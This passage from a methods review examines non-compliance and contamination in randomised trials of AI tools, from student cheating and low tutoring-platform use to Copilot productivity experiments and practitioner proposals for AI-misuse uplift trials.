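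The survey's difference in use, 0.60, would give a complier effect of 0.44, so the choice between these two records has little effect on the estimate. If 18 per cent of the control arm had secretly used AI, the difference in use would fall to about 0.51 and the complier effect would rise to 0.53.

More seriously, some students broke the rules on the test itself, where AI was forbidden in both arms. Proctors caught about 3 per cent of the control arm and 9 per cent of the AI arm using forbidden resources. In the survey, 2 per cent of the control arm and 11 per cent of the AI arm admitted using AI when it wasn't allowed. About 5 per cent of the control arm and 17 per cent of the AI arm were either caught by proctors or admitted a violation in the survey.

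The students caught by proctors and those who admitted using AI were almost entirely different people. The published rates imply that proctors caught about a dozen students across both arms, and only about two of them also admitted using AI. Some of the others may have been looking at notes, which the survey question didn't cover. Even so, with so little overlap, both methods probably missed other violations.

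Contractor and Reyes rightly kept the rule-breakers in the main analysis, since removing them would have taken over three times as many people from the AI arm as from the control arm. Instead, they estimated how much the cheating could have contributed to the ITT. Students who cheated scored 17.4 points higher than those who didn't, and cheating was 12.6 percentage points more common in the AI arm. Multiplying the two gives 2.2 points, about a third of the ITT. They call this "at most a modest fraction", assuming that cheating caused the entire gap in scores. But if weaker students were more likely to cheat, cheating may have raised their scores by more than 17.4 points, so a third isn't a firm upper limit.

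Cheating also breaks an assumption behind the complier formula, because assignment to the AI arm then affects scores other than through using AI to learn. Subtracting the 2.2 points leaves an ITT of 4.5 points and reduces the complier effect from 10 points to 6.7. The test a week later is better evidence of learning, since cheating on the first test couldn't directly raise scores on the second. The AI arm still scored 5.1 points higher on the second test, which is again 0.27 standard deviations because scores on this longer test varied less.

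### Tools that students leave unused

Students often use AI much less when they have to fit it into ordinary coursework. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) reports a trial in a free online programming course with 5,831 active students. The researchers gave 3,581 of them a GPT-4 chat window on the course site and announced it by email. When an optional exam opened nine days later, only 510 of the 3,581 (14.2 per cent) had used it. If nobody else gained access because of the trial, the two groups' rates of use differed by 14.2 percentage points. The trial would then provide about as much information on the effect of use as a trial of 120 students who all followed their assignment.

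Scheduling time for the tool doesn't guarantee use either. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) studied an AI platform that teaches reading to children in two American school districts. Both arms had the platform. The control arm worked on it alone, and the treatment arm worked in small groups with a human tutor, so the trials measured the effect of adding a tutor to the AI.

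Each child was supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks, depending on the site. The platform recorded how many minutes each child was logged in and how many stories the child read. The story count is a useful check on the minutes, because a child can stay logged in without paying attention.

| Children working alone | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used the platform | 60.7% | 53.3% |
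| Average minutes a week, all children | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Average minutes in weeks when a child used it | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Stories read a week | 0.28 | 1.14 |

The paper's tables show that the averages of two to five minutes a week include children who never used the platform, although its abstract describes them as averages for users. Users alone averaged about 3.6 minutes a week in District A and 9.8 in District B. The company that provides the platform says children typically start to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

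A child with no minutes in a week may have refused to use the platform, been absent, or been in a school where the session never took place, and these figures don't distinguish between those cases. On average, children used the platform in only four or five weeks of the trial, but for a reasonable time in those weeks, which suggests that many sessions didn't happen. Use also varied a lot between schools, and at one it averaged 18.3 minutes a week without tutors. To separate reluctance from lack of opportunity, researchers would need an attendance register for the sessions as well as the platform's log.

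The tutors were there to encourage the children and sort out technical problems, and they didn't teach reading. They spent about half of each session on conversation, which left 15 minutes for the platform. Use still rose, by 1.0 minute a week in District A (where chance could explain the increase) and 4.4 minutes in District B. Children with tutors also read 71 per cent more stories in District A and 80 per cent more in District B. The tutors had no detectable effect on whether a child ever used the platform, so the gains came mainly from more use by children who would have tried it anyway.

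Reading scores did not improve. The estimated effects were slightly negative, at −0.05 standard deviations in District A (interval roughly −0.22 to 0.12) and −0.13 in District B (roughly −0.41 to 0.15). But the tutors added only about 22 minutes of use per child over the whole trial in District A and 98 minutes in District B. Even with a tutor, the average child used the platform for about 3 minutes a week in one district and 10 in the other. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence on whether the platform teaches reading to children who use it as intended.

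Comparing light and heavy users wouldn't answer that question. Among children working alone, those who used the platform tended to be better readers already and were less likely to receive special education.

Teachers can get nearly everyone to open a tool by making it homework. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) reports a trial with 759 students on a business course, each of whom had to talk to an AI tool before two randomly chosen class discussions out of ten. They couldn't use the tool before the other eight. Among the 504 students whose sessions the researchers observed, between 92 and 99 per cent of those assigned to use the tool before a given session submitted a conversation, but only 38 to 67 per cent talked to it for at least ten minutes, the researchers' threshold for "qualifying use". The requirement to submit a conversation evidently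 produced many short ones, and a complier effect based on the ten-minute threshold would wrongly attribute any benefit from these short conversations to the longer ones.

### Encouraging use when everyone has access

Sometimes researchers can neither require a tool nor withhold it. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a version of ChatGPT for an econometrics course at a Chilean university, using notes and exams from ten semesters of the course. University rules didn't allow him to deny anyone access, so he used an encouragement design, in which everyone has access and researchers randomly choose whom to encourage to use the tool.

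A third of the students received three emails about the assistant before the midterm exam. The first arrived at noon on Monday with a link, the second on Tuesday with a sample question, and the last on Wednesday morning with a short video. The exam was at six that evening. The other students could find the assistant on the course website, and many did.

| | Without emails | Change due to emails (standard error) |
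|---|---|---|
| Knew about the assistant | 66% | +21 points (5) |
| Reported using it | 51% | +11 points (6) |
| Midterm grade, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.05 (0.12) |

The complier formula works here too, with the emails in place of access. About half the class used the assistant without an email, and nearly 40 per cent didn't use it even with one. The compliers are the remaining 11 per cent, who used it only because of the emails. Dividing the effect on grades (0.05 standard deviations) by the rise in use (0.11) gives 0.48 standard deviations when calculated from the unrounded figures, with a standard error of 1.04.

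The usual interval around that estimate runs from −1.6 to 2.5 standard deviations. At the low end, using the assistant would drop an average student to about the bottom 5 per cent of the class, and at the high end it would raise the same student to the top 1 per cent. Even this interval is too narrow, because the rise in use could be zero, with an interval of about −1 to 23 points.

So the rise in use was far too small to give a useful estimate of the effect of use. If the assistant helped compliers as much as ChatGPT helped those at Middlebury, by 0.40 standard deviations, the emails would have raised the average grade by 0.04, almost exactly what Gallegos found. But the data fit an assistant that did nothing equally well. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.40 benefit to compliers, he would have needed about 16,000 students. With the 303 he had, the emails would have had to raise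 use by about 80 percentage points, which was impossible because half the class was already using the assistant.

Gallegos concludes that increasing adoption is "not sufficient to generate measurable learning gains", though he acknowledges in a note that a larger sample might have detected a small effect. The trial shows that the emails themselves were unlikely to raise average midterm grades by more than about 0.3 standard deviations. That finding could help a university decide whether to send such emails, but it doesn't show that the assistant is ineffective.

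The measure of use is also open to doubt, because the assistant didn't track individuals and the figures come from a voluntary survey stapled to the exam paper. Students who had just received three emails promoting the assistant may have been more willing to say they had used it. In a later survey in the same course, about 17 per cent of the students whom Gallegos had not emailed wrongly said they had received his emails.

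By the final exam, 95 per cent of control students reported studying with ordinary AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Any students the emails persuaded to use the assistant may just have switched from another chatbot, so even a precise estimate of the complier effect might have measured only the value of the assistant's course materials.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the class again. This time the emails gave advice on using the assistant as a tutor, with prompts for students to copy. Reported use rose by 11 points, as before, but exam grades rose by 0.22 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). He infers that how students use AI matters more than whether they adopt it.

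That may be right, but the comparison between the two trials is weak. Their results differ by 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.15, so chance could explain the difference. The second set of emails could also have helped students who never opened the assistant. The course coordinators sent the suggested prompts a day or two before the exam, and the prompts named topics to practise, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and probit and logit models. A student could have taken the list as a hint and gone back to the textbook. Gallegos accepts that the emails may have influenced study habits directly, and describes the result as the effect of the whole package of guidance.

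### Assigning brief or engaged use

Researchers can also randomise how students use AI. *AI and College Student Learning* describes an experiment in late 2023 with 660 undergraduates on introductory science and mathematics courses. The researchers randomly assigned them to no use, brief use or engaging use of ChatGPT during a quiz. More than half of those assigned to use AI didn't comply. Among those who complied, brief use significantly lowered quiz scores, while engaging use raised them considerably.

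Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, analysed the conversations from what appears to be the same experiment. They report that 182 of the 216 consenting students assigned to use AI (84 per cent) did so on at least one problem. This is hard to reconcile with the larger study's finding that more than half did not comply, unless the two papers count differently. The larger study may have counted compliance problem by problem. Its 660 students produced 2,045 observations, or about three problems each. At that rate, the 216 students would have faced about 670 problems, and Zheng and colleagues analysed 315 conversations, enough to cover 47 per cent of them. Students who tried ChatGPT once and then stopped would count as users in Zheng and colleagues' figure but mostly as non-users in a problem-by-problem count.

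The larger study attributes the low use to students' greater trust in the peers who normally led their study groups. That is plausible, since many students were still unfamiliar with ChatGPT, but others may have found the quiz easy or run out of time, and an empty chat log doesn't show which reason applied.

The conversations are more informative about students who did use ChatGPT. Zheng and colleagues gave each conversation four yes-or-no labels: whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its answer was relevant to the question, whether the student followed the advice, and whether the student's final answer was right. These labels distinguish a student who ignored good advice from one who followed bad advice. They don't show whether a student who followed good advice already knew the answer, because nobody recorded the student's answer before the conversation. The students relied very little on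 ChatGPT.

Opposite effects for brief and engaged use would be striking, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers formed the groups. Suppose they had given one arm free use of ChatGPT and divided the users afterwards by how much they engaged with it. In the invented class below, ChatGPT has no effect on anyone.

| Kind of student | Share of class | Quiz score, with or without AI | Use if given ChatGPT |
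|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 30% | 80 | Engaged |
| Hurried | 30% | 50 | Brief |
| Uninterested | 40% | 65 | None |

The control arm contains the same mix and averages 65. Compared with that average, engaged users would appear to gain 15 points from ChatGPT and brief users would appear to lose 15, even though ChatGPT had no effect on either group.

Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to separate students who worked with ChatGPT from students who had it do the work. They compared each group with the whole control arm, adjusting for background. On the test a week later, the first group was ahead of the control arm by 0.29 standard deviations and the second by 0.19. Neither result was statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and the gap between them was smaller than the standard error of either. Even a large gap might have arisen because students who ask for explanations differ from those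 who don't.

The quiz experiment avoided this problem by assigning brief and engaging use at random in advance. The three arms are comparable as assigned, so a difference in average scores between the two AI arms would be a fair estimate of the effect of assigning one kind of use instead of the other.

The complier effects need more careful interpretation because, with so much non-compliance, the two groups of compliers may contain different people. Under the usual assumptions, the formula compares students willing to engage at length with similar students in the control arm, and does the same for students willing to use ChatGPT briefly. Each effect can therefore be correct for its own group. But perhaps only keen students would put up with a long conversation, while hurried students would also agree to a short conversation. If ChatGPT helped keen students and harmed hurried ones however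 long they used it, the two complier effects could still have opposite signs.

Students who comply only partly can also distort the estimate. Suppose that, of 100 students assigned to engaging use, 30 engage fully and gain 10 points each, 20 use ChatGPT briefly and lose 5 points each, and 50 don't use it. The average rises by 2 points. If only the 30 count as compliers, the formula gives 2 ÷ 0.30, or 6.7 points, instead of 10, because the average includes the brief users' losses. A practice session before the quiz, or an interface that guided students through a full conversation, might have reduced the number of brief users.

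## Coding assistants at work: estimating the effect on those who adopt

In a class of 303 students, Gallegos's emails persuaded only about one in nine to use the assistant, so his trial revealed little about the effect of using it. Large employers can randomise access for thousands of people and record use automatically. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three such experiments with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. It estimates that developers who adopted Copilot completed 26 per cent more tasks a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points.

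The experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested code as people typed. Neither the 26 per cent nor METR's early-2025 slowdown is a guide to the agents developers use now. The experiments are still a good example of applying the complier formula to real usage records where adoption was slow and kept changing.

### Three companies and their usage records

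The companies were Microsoft (which owns Copilot), the consulting firm Accenture, and a large electronics manufacturer that Cui and colleagues don't name. They ran the experiments to help decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and shared the data with the researchers.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
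| Random assignment | By person or team, 50% to the AI arm | By person, 61% to the AI arm | By team, to an earlier or later invitation |
| Encouragement | Emails | Email, optional training, managers' encouragement | None |
| Adoption in the AI arm | 8.5% after two weeks, 42.5% after reminders in February | 61.7% after 21 weeks | Rose as invitations went out, then levelled off |
| Control arm gained access | April 2023 | December 2023 | Within six weeks |
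| Adoption before then | 10 people | 1 person | Early adopters excluded |
| Later adoption, AI arm and control arm | 75.6% and 64.0% (January 2024) | 69.4% and 24.4% (April 2024) | No separate control arm |

Copilot's records include the number of suggestions each developer received and accepted. At Microsoft, developers accepted about a quarter of the suggestions. The main analysis uses much less of this detail, counting developers as adopters from the first time they use Copilot, even if they never open it again. For the early months at Microsoft, when the detailed records were missing, it counts developers as adopters from when they signed up.

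The 26 per cent is therefore the effect of starting to use Copilot, averaged over people who kept using it and people who gave up. If some of those who signed up at Microsoft never used it, the effect on those who did was larger.

Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment in April 2023 after layoffs that included 42 per cent of the participants. Microsoft then stopped logging some of the Copilot use, so there are no adoption data for the control arm until October. Cui and colleagues assumed that nobody in that arm had adopted Copilot before then, and estimated that adoption reduced completed tasks by 39 per cent (standard error 37). They call this assumption conservative because hidden use in the control arm would make the estimated effect too small, but the estimate is negative, so correcting for hidden use would move it further below zero. Including this experiment would lower the overall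 result from 26 to 21 per cent.

### From assignment to the effect of adoption

The main outcome is the number of pull requests a developer completes each week. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review, and is roughly one finished piece of work. Before the experiment, developers in Microsoft's control arm averaged 0.86 a week.

Here, random assignment is used to estimate the effect of use, and economists call it an instrument for use. The calculation below covers the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, before most of the control arm could get Copilot.

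1. Developers in the AI arm completed 3.91 per cent more pull requests than those in the control arm, with a standard error of 3.83. This is the ITT.
2. Averaged over the 29 weeks, the share of developers who had adopted Copilot was about 17.6 percentage points higher in the AI arm. (This figure is implied by the published estimates in steps 1 and 3.)
3. Dividing the ITT by the difference in use gives the effect on compliers: 3.91 ÷ 0.176 = 22.2 per cent.
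4. Dividing the standard error in the same way gives 3.83 ÷ 0.176 = 21.8. The published standard error is 22.0.

An adopter therefore completed about one extra pull request every five weeks, but the estimate is barely larger than its standard error, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

The difference in use in step 2 is surprisingly small given that 44.2 per cent of developers had adopted Copilot by the end of the period. Most of them adopted it only after the February reminders, having spent five months without it. Dividing by the final adoption rate would give about 9 per cent instead of 22. Researchers can make the same mistake in any trial that lasts several weeks if they record who ever used the AI but not when each person started.

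At Accenture, the ITT over the first 21 weeks was 9.41 per cent (standard error 9.65). Training and encouragement from managers brought the average difference in use to about 0.50, so the effect on compliers was 18.7 per cent (standard error 19.0). The ITT at Accenture was more than twice as large as at Microsoft, but the estimated effect of adoption was slightly smaller.

### Giving more weight to the informative weeks

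Cui and colleagues' main estimates also use the months after the control arm gained access. The two arms still differed in adoption then, but less and less, so those months add more noise than information if every week counts equally. They therefore weighted each week by that week's difference in adoption. Leaving aside adjustments for individual developers and calendar weeks, the estimate is

effect of adoption = Σ(difference in adoption × ITT) ÷ Σ(difference in adoption)²

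where Σ means adding up over all the weeks. At Microsoft, the difference was about 8 points in September 2022, about 42 in mid-March 2023 and 12 in January 2024. A week in mid-March therefore had about five times the weight of a week in the previous September.

| | Developers analysed | Effect of adoption on pull requests (standard error) | Share of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% (12.9) | 64% |
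| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% (18.7) | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% (42.6) | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | 26.1% (10.3) | |

The pooled estimate gives more weight to the more precise results. The manufacturer had over 60 per cent of the developers but gets only 6 per cent of the weight, because its teams differed in access for at most six weeks. Accenture had about a tenth as many developers but gets five times the weight.

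The 95 per cent interval for the pooled estimate runs from about 6 to 46 per cent, despite a sample of nearly 5,000 developers. Cui and colleagues give several reasons for the wide range. Output varies a lot from week to week, and developers complete no pull requests in most weeks. Adoption at Microsoft was low until shortly before the control arm got access, Accenture had only a few hundred participants, and the manufacturer's rollout was short. Results also vary across the experiments, according to the abstract of the *Management Science* version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

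The pooled result is statistically significant only with the weighting. Without it, the estimate is 18.7 per cent with a standard error of 15.1, and the Microsoft estimate falls from 27.4 to 10.5 per cent. Weighting is a sensible way to reduce noise, and the weights depend on adoption rather than output, so they don't favour weeks in which Copilot looked good. But nobody registered the analysis before the experiments began, and a sceptic could reasonably want the weighted method confirmed on new data. Weighting also changes whose experience the estimate describes.

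### Compliers change from month to month

In September 2022, the compliers at Microsoft were the few developers who signed up after a single email. By mid-March 2023, they also included developers who had needed one or two reminders. These later adopters may have been busier or less enthusiastic than the first group, and Copilot may have helped them by a different amount.

The group of compliers changed again when the control arm got access. For example, a control developer might have adopted Copilot in May 2023 but would have adopted it in March if she had received the emails. In March she was a complier, because her arm determined whether she had adopted it. By June she was an always-user, because she would have had it in either arm.

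In January 2024 only about 12 per cent of participants were still compliers, meaning they would have adopted Copilot by then if assigned to the AI arm but not if assigned to the control arm. Microsoft didn't email the control arm when that arm gained access, so some of these people may just have needed an invitation. The weighted estimate mostly describes the compliers of spring 2023.

Cui and colleagues explain that this selection could raise or lower the estimate. If junior developers are more likely to read every email and also gain more from Copilot, the effect on compliers would be larger than the effect on everyone. But it would be smaller if the people with time for such emails are those who write little code. The method of encouragement also matters, since Accenture's developers may have adopted Copilot to please their managers, while Microsoft's were freer to adopt it only if they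 expected it to help.

### Could assignment affect output in other ways?

The complier formula attributes the whole difference in outcomes between the arms to adoption. A small difference in use between the arms magnifies any error in that assumption. Suppose the emails at Microsoft, which promoted Copilot as a way to be more productive, led everyone in the AI arm to complete 1 per cent more pull requests, whether or not they used it. The estimate for the first 29 weeks would rise by 1 ÷ 0.176, or 5.7 percentage points. At Accenture, the same 1 per cent would add only 2 points, because more people adopted Copilot.

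Accenture's training is unlikely to have improved anyone's general programming skills, since it covered what Copilot is, how to install it and how to use it. The managers are a bigger concern, because a developer whose manager keeps asking about a productivity tool may submit work more often even if she never installs it.

Other AI tools could also affect the result. ChatGPT came out three months into Microsoft's experiment, and Copilot's records don't show who used ChatGPT. If both arms used it equally, the formula still works, but it estimates what Copilot added for people who already had ChatGPT. If control developers turned to ChatGPT because they couldn't get Copilot, the estimate partly compares two AI tools and understates the benefit over having neither. But Microsoft's emails may have made some people curious about AI in general, and the estimate for Copilot would then include whatever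 they gained from ChatGPT.

Once both arms have access, assignment can also affect output through experience with Copilot. In June 2023, adopters in Microsoft's AI arm had often been using Copilot for months longer than adopters in the control arm, but the analysis treats them the same. If people improve with practice, some of the difference in output comes from practice rather than from adoption. The weighting limits this problem by giving less influence to the months when both arms have access.

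Finally, developers review one another's code. If Copilot users submitted more pull requests, their colleagues in the control arm may have spent more time reviewing and less time writing, which would exaggerate the estimated benefit. Microsoft assigned about two thirds of its participants by team, which should have reduced this bias.

### Adopters compared with everyone else

Cui and colleagues also made a non-randomised comparison of how output changed among developers who adopted Copilot and those who hadn't yet. Adoption was associated with 7.6 per cent more pull requests at Microsoft (standard error 2.5) and 52.7 per cent more at Accenture (standard error 9.5). These estimates are much more precise than the experimental ones, but they are valid only if adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else's. The estimate is much lower than the experimental one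 at Microsoft and much higher at Accenture, so researchers can't assume that the comparison's bias always goes in one direction. A different statistical model cuts the Accenture figure to 22.5 per cent.

More recent studies of coding tools at Microsoft have far more usage data but no random assignment. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks. They estimate that engineers complete 40.5 per cent more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same amount of coding time. Comparing each engineer's weeks with one another removes lasting differences in skill, and adjusting for coding time accounts for people using Copilot more in busy weeks. Neither method accounts for differences in the work itself. A week of small, routine fixes might involve both more Copilot use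 and more pull requests than a week spent on one difficult design.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies newer tools, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which developers at Microsoft began using in January 2026. It compares people who used either tool in the first week of the rollout with people who never used them. People in both groups chose whether to use the tools, and those who started in the first week may have been about to begin a large coding project anyway.

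### Microsoft 365 Copilot: any use and regular use

Microsoft also sells a Copilot for office work, which can summarise emails and meetings and draft documents. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied it in an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers were assigned a licence, and the researchers followed each firm for up to six months. Microsoft's software recorded when people in both arms used Copilot and how long they spent on email, in meetings and in documents.

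About 10 per cent of the AI arm never used Copilot. The average worker in that arm used it in 41 per cent of weeks, and only 1.6 per cent used it every week. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55 per cent at the start and settled at about 37 per cent. The coding experiments used a measure like the share of people who have ever used the tool, which can't fall and so would not have shown this decline.

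Average use also ranged from 6 per cent of weeks at one firm to 75 per cent at another. A worker's firm predicted use better than their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents did, so a trial at a single company could easily give a misleading picture of adoption.

Workers had spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the experiment. The estimated saving depends heavily on what counts as use.

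| Estimate | Hours saved on email each week |
|---|---|
| Effect of assignment (ITT) | 1.29 (standard error 0.19) |
| Effect of any use | About 1.4 |
| Effect of use in at least half the weeks | 3.56 (standard error 0.44) |

The middle row divides the ITT by 0.90, ignoring the few control workers who obtained licences. The last row is Dillon and colleagues' own estimate for regular users, which implies a difference of about 0.36 in regular use between the arms.

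Like other estimates based on a strict threshold, the figure of 3.56 hours for regular users includes any time that occasional users saved. If Copilot saves the same amount of time in every week that someone uses it, the saving is about 3.1 hours for each week of use (1.29 divided by 0.41), or slightly more after allowing for use in the control arm. Someone who used it in 60 per cent of weeks would then save about 1.9 hours a week on average. The truth is probably in between, since regular users may have learned to get more out of it.

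In an earlier version of the paper, with 6,000 workers, Dillon and colleagues reported that being assigned Copilot saved workers 1.4 hours and using it saved them 3 hours. The later version has a slightly smaller effect of assignment but a larger effect of use. Readers who compared only the effects of use might think that Copilot had become more helpful.

The records of email time start counting when a worker opens an email, so they may miss time spent reading a summary that Copilot produced elsewhere. Some of the time apparently saved could therefore have been spent reading those summaries. Workers with Copilot still replied to about as many email threads as before, which suggests that they weren't just neglecting their email.

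The participants may not have been the people for whom Copilot mattered most. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because everyone in it had only a 50 per cent chance of getting a licence. Developers in METR's study held back tasks for a similar reason.

### What a misuse trial can borrow

Researchers running a misuse trial could copy the way these experiments recorded adoption. They need to know when each person in either arm first used the AI and how often they used it afterwards. Weekly figures would show whether the difference in use between the arms was much smaller on average over the trial than at the end, as at Microsoft, and whether people lost interest, as many office workers did.

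Researchers running uplift trials could also copy Dillon and colleagues' main table, which puts the effect of assignment and the effect of use in neighbouring columns. Better still, they could add the difference in use between the groups and a second definition of use. Readers could then see that the 1.4-hour effect of assignment and the 3.56-hour effect of use come from the same experiment.

Misuse trials can't recruit as many participants as the workplace coding trials did. With output as variable and adoption as high as at Accenture, a trial would need about 1,300 developers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 26 per cent effect. Misuse trials also rarely have months of each participant's earlier work for comparison, which both groups of researchers had.

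However, a small trial can make up for much of this by getting people to follow their assignment. Multiplying the number of participants by the square of the difference in use between groups gives the equivalent number of people who all followed their assignment. That number is about 47 for the first 29 weeks at Microsoft (1,521 × 0.176²), about 80 for Accenture's first 21 weeks, and about 130 for Active Site's wet-laboratory trial, which had 153 participants and a difference in use of about 0.92. The comparison ignores how much the outcomes vary and how long each person took part, but it shows how much Microsoft lost by waiting five months to send a reminder.

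## Proposed common practice: practitioner interviews and the STREAM standard

Researchers have no agreed way to get participants in an uplift trial to follow their assignment, or to report how well participants followed it. Two groups have made proposals. Paskov and colleagues collected advice from people who run uplift trials, and McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a standard for what AI developers should disclose about safety tests.

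### What practitioners reported

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Most interviewees had worked on just one uplift study. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Six were mainly about biology, and seven looked at least partly at what an attacker could do with AI. Three of the studies will probably never be public, for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews include experience that readers can't get from papers. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although developers run some of the trials that matter most for release decisions.

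The paper distinguishes contamination from spillover, in which a chatbot's advice reaches control participants second-hand. Researchers can use the complier formula to correct for contamination if they know how many people used a forbidden tool, but they can't use it to correct for spillover.

One interviewee, Expert A, expected cheating to be "much more salient" than in drug trials, especially when the control arm has internet access. This is only one person's expectation, and the rates in published trials vary widely, apparently depending on the setting. About 5 per cent of the control arm admitted using AI in the wet-laboratory trial, compared with 35 per cent detected in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot.

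Paskov and colleagues classify both kinds of interference as problems that standard remedies from other fields don't adequately solve. Yet most of the remedies their interviewees proposed are standard ones, which the paper lists without testing.

### Monitoring the control arm and removing violators

The interviewees suggested monitoring control participants' use of AI and removing those who break the rules. Monitoring is sound because it gives researchers the number of AI users in the control arm, which they need for the complier formula, and it probably deters some participants from using AI. But researchers should monitor both arms in the same way. If only the control participants know that someone is watching their screens, they may work harder, and the arms would differ in effort as well as AI use.

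Removing violators is a mistake in most trials. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone, and each arm has 100 people, 20 of whom would use AI even if it were forbidden. The other 80 succeed 20 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if researchers drop the control arm's violators from the analysis.

| The 20 potential violators | Violators dropped | Success in AI arm | Success in rest of control arm | Apparent effect of AI |
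|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen people, 50% succeed | All 20 | 26 of 100 (26%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | +6 points |
| Keen people, 50% succeed | Half of them | 26 of 100 (26%) | 21 of 90 (23.3%) | +2.7 points |
| Strugglers, 5% succeed | All 20 | 17 of 100 (17%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | −3 points |

If the researchers had dropped nobody, the arms would have had equal success rates in every row. The AI arm also contains 20 people who would have cheated in the control arm, but nobody can identify them because they are following the rules. Dropping the people who cheated in the control arm therefore leaves two arms with different kinds of people. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, researchers preserve the benefits of randomisation by analysing all randomised participants in their assigned arms.

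Kelly and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which violations lead to exclusion and having blinded reviewers apply the rules. This stops researchers from choosing the exclusions that suit them, but it doesn't remove the bias, because only control participants can break a rule against using AI. Even a reviewer who doesn't know anyone's arm will exclude people only from the control arm under that rule.

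Removing violators could also mean sending them home, which is worse because nobody then measures their results. Researchers should let them finish the trial and should record both their AI use and their results.

### What an amnesty can recover

Another proposal is an "amnesty" period after the study, when participants can admit violations without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. A short survey would be an easy way to run one, and it could uncover AI use on a phone or at home that doesn't appear in the study's own records.

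The number of participants who admit using AI is a minimum. When Veselovsky and colleagues promised online workers that their answers would not affect their pay, only 11 of the 31 most likely to have used AI admitted it. If control participants in the wet-laboratory trial were equally reluctant, the four admissions there would mean about 11 users in total, which would barely change the estimate for cell culture.

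The same reluctance would matter much more in a trial with more cheating. Suppose everyone in the AI arm uses AI and 20 per cent of the control arm admit to using it. The true rate in the control arm could then be about 56 per cent, which would cut the difference in use between the arms from 0.80 to 0.44 and nearly double the complier estimate. Researchers can't assume that their own participants will admit to cheating at the same rate as online workers, so they should show the estimate for several rates of hidden use.

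Researchers can't learn from an amnesty how someone would have done without AI, so they shouldn't use confessions to exclude people, as the interviewees suggested. Excluding those who confess would remove the honest violators from the control arm and keep the dishonest ones. Confessions are more useful as a record of AI use, to supplement logs and proctors' observations.

Researchers should announce an amnesty for breaking the ban only after the last session, because participants who expect one have less reason to obey. They should ask both arms about violations, because people in the AI arm may have used other tools at home.

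### Separate schedules and restricted laptops

Interviewees also suggested separating the trial arms by scheduling them at different times or recruiting participants from different places. This reduces spillover but doesn't stop a control participant from using AI on a phone. Separation can also prevent accidents in shared laboratories. McCaslin and colleagues point out that someone who contaminates a shared hood can ruin the next user's samples.

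Separate schedules can introduce a new difference between the arms. If the AI arm always comes in the morning and the control arm in the evening, the control participants may be more tired or have different supervisors. Swapping the times every week would largely solve this.

Restricted laptops and blocked websites make contamination harder, but they also change what the trial measures. Suppose 12 per cent of novices succeed with a web free of AI, 20 per cent succeed with today's web and its free chatbots, and 29 per cent succeed when they also have a new model. A trial with strict blocking would measure an uplift of 17 percentage points, while a trial whose control arm may use today's tools would measure 9. Both figures are correct, but the first is the effect of AI compared with no AI, and the second is what the new model adds to the tools people already have.

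One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the point of comparison hide a large change overall. Relying on the smaller figure carries this risk, even though it may seem more relevant to a release decision. If three successive models each added 9 points to the one before, each trial would report a modest uplift, but the total would be 27 points. Strict blocking keeps the point of comparison fixed, but it becomes less realistic every year and may remove resources that a real attacker would have. For example, the control arm in the wet-laboratory trial couldn't ask questions on forums.

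Medical researchers face a similar choice. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* distinguishes explanatory trials, in which researchers estimate a treatment's effect under ideal conditions and try to increase adherence, from pragmatic trials, in which they estimate its effect in ordinary care without trying to increase adherence. Researchers need to record what participants received in both kinds of trial. An uplift trial with looser controls therefore needs better records of AI use in the control arm.

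### Paying people to comply

Several interviewees thought researchers should reward compliance instead of relying only on monitoring. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that bonuses for good performance discourage compliance by giving the control arm a reason to cheat.

A rough calculation shows that it is hard to deter cheating with payments unless researchers also monitor participants. In the invented trial of 200 novices, AI raises a complier's chance of success from 20 to 35 per cent. If success earns a $200 bonus, secretly using AI is worth $30 on average. Suppose participants lose a compliance payment if they are caught. If researchers catch one cheat in ten, the payment would have to be $300 to deter someone who cares only about money. If they catch one in a hundred, which is plausible for phone use at home, it would have to be $3,000. Many people will follow the rules for other reasons,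 but the payment works only if researchers can tell who complied.

Compliance payments also conflict with an amnesty, because participants are unlikely to confess before being paid. Researchers would have to settle all payments before offering one. Cancelling the control arm's performance bonus would not solve the problem, because the arms would then be motivated differently. Kelly and colleagues suggest, on ethical grounds, offering the control group access to the AI after the study. This might also reduce cheating a little by making the ban feel fairer.

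### What STREAM asks about uplift trials

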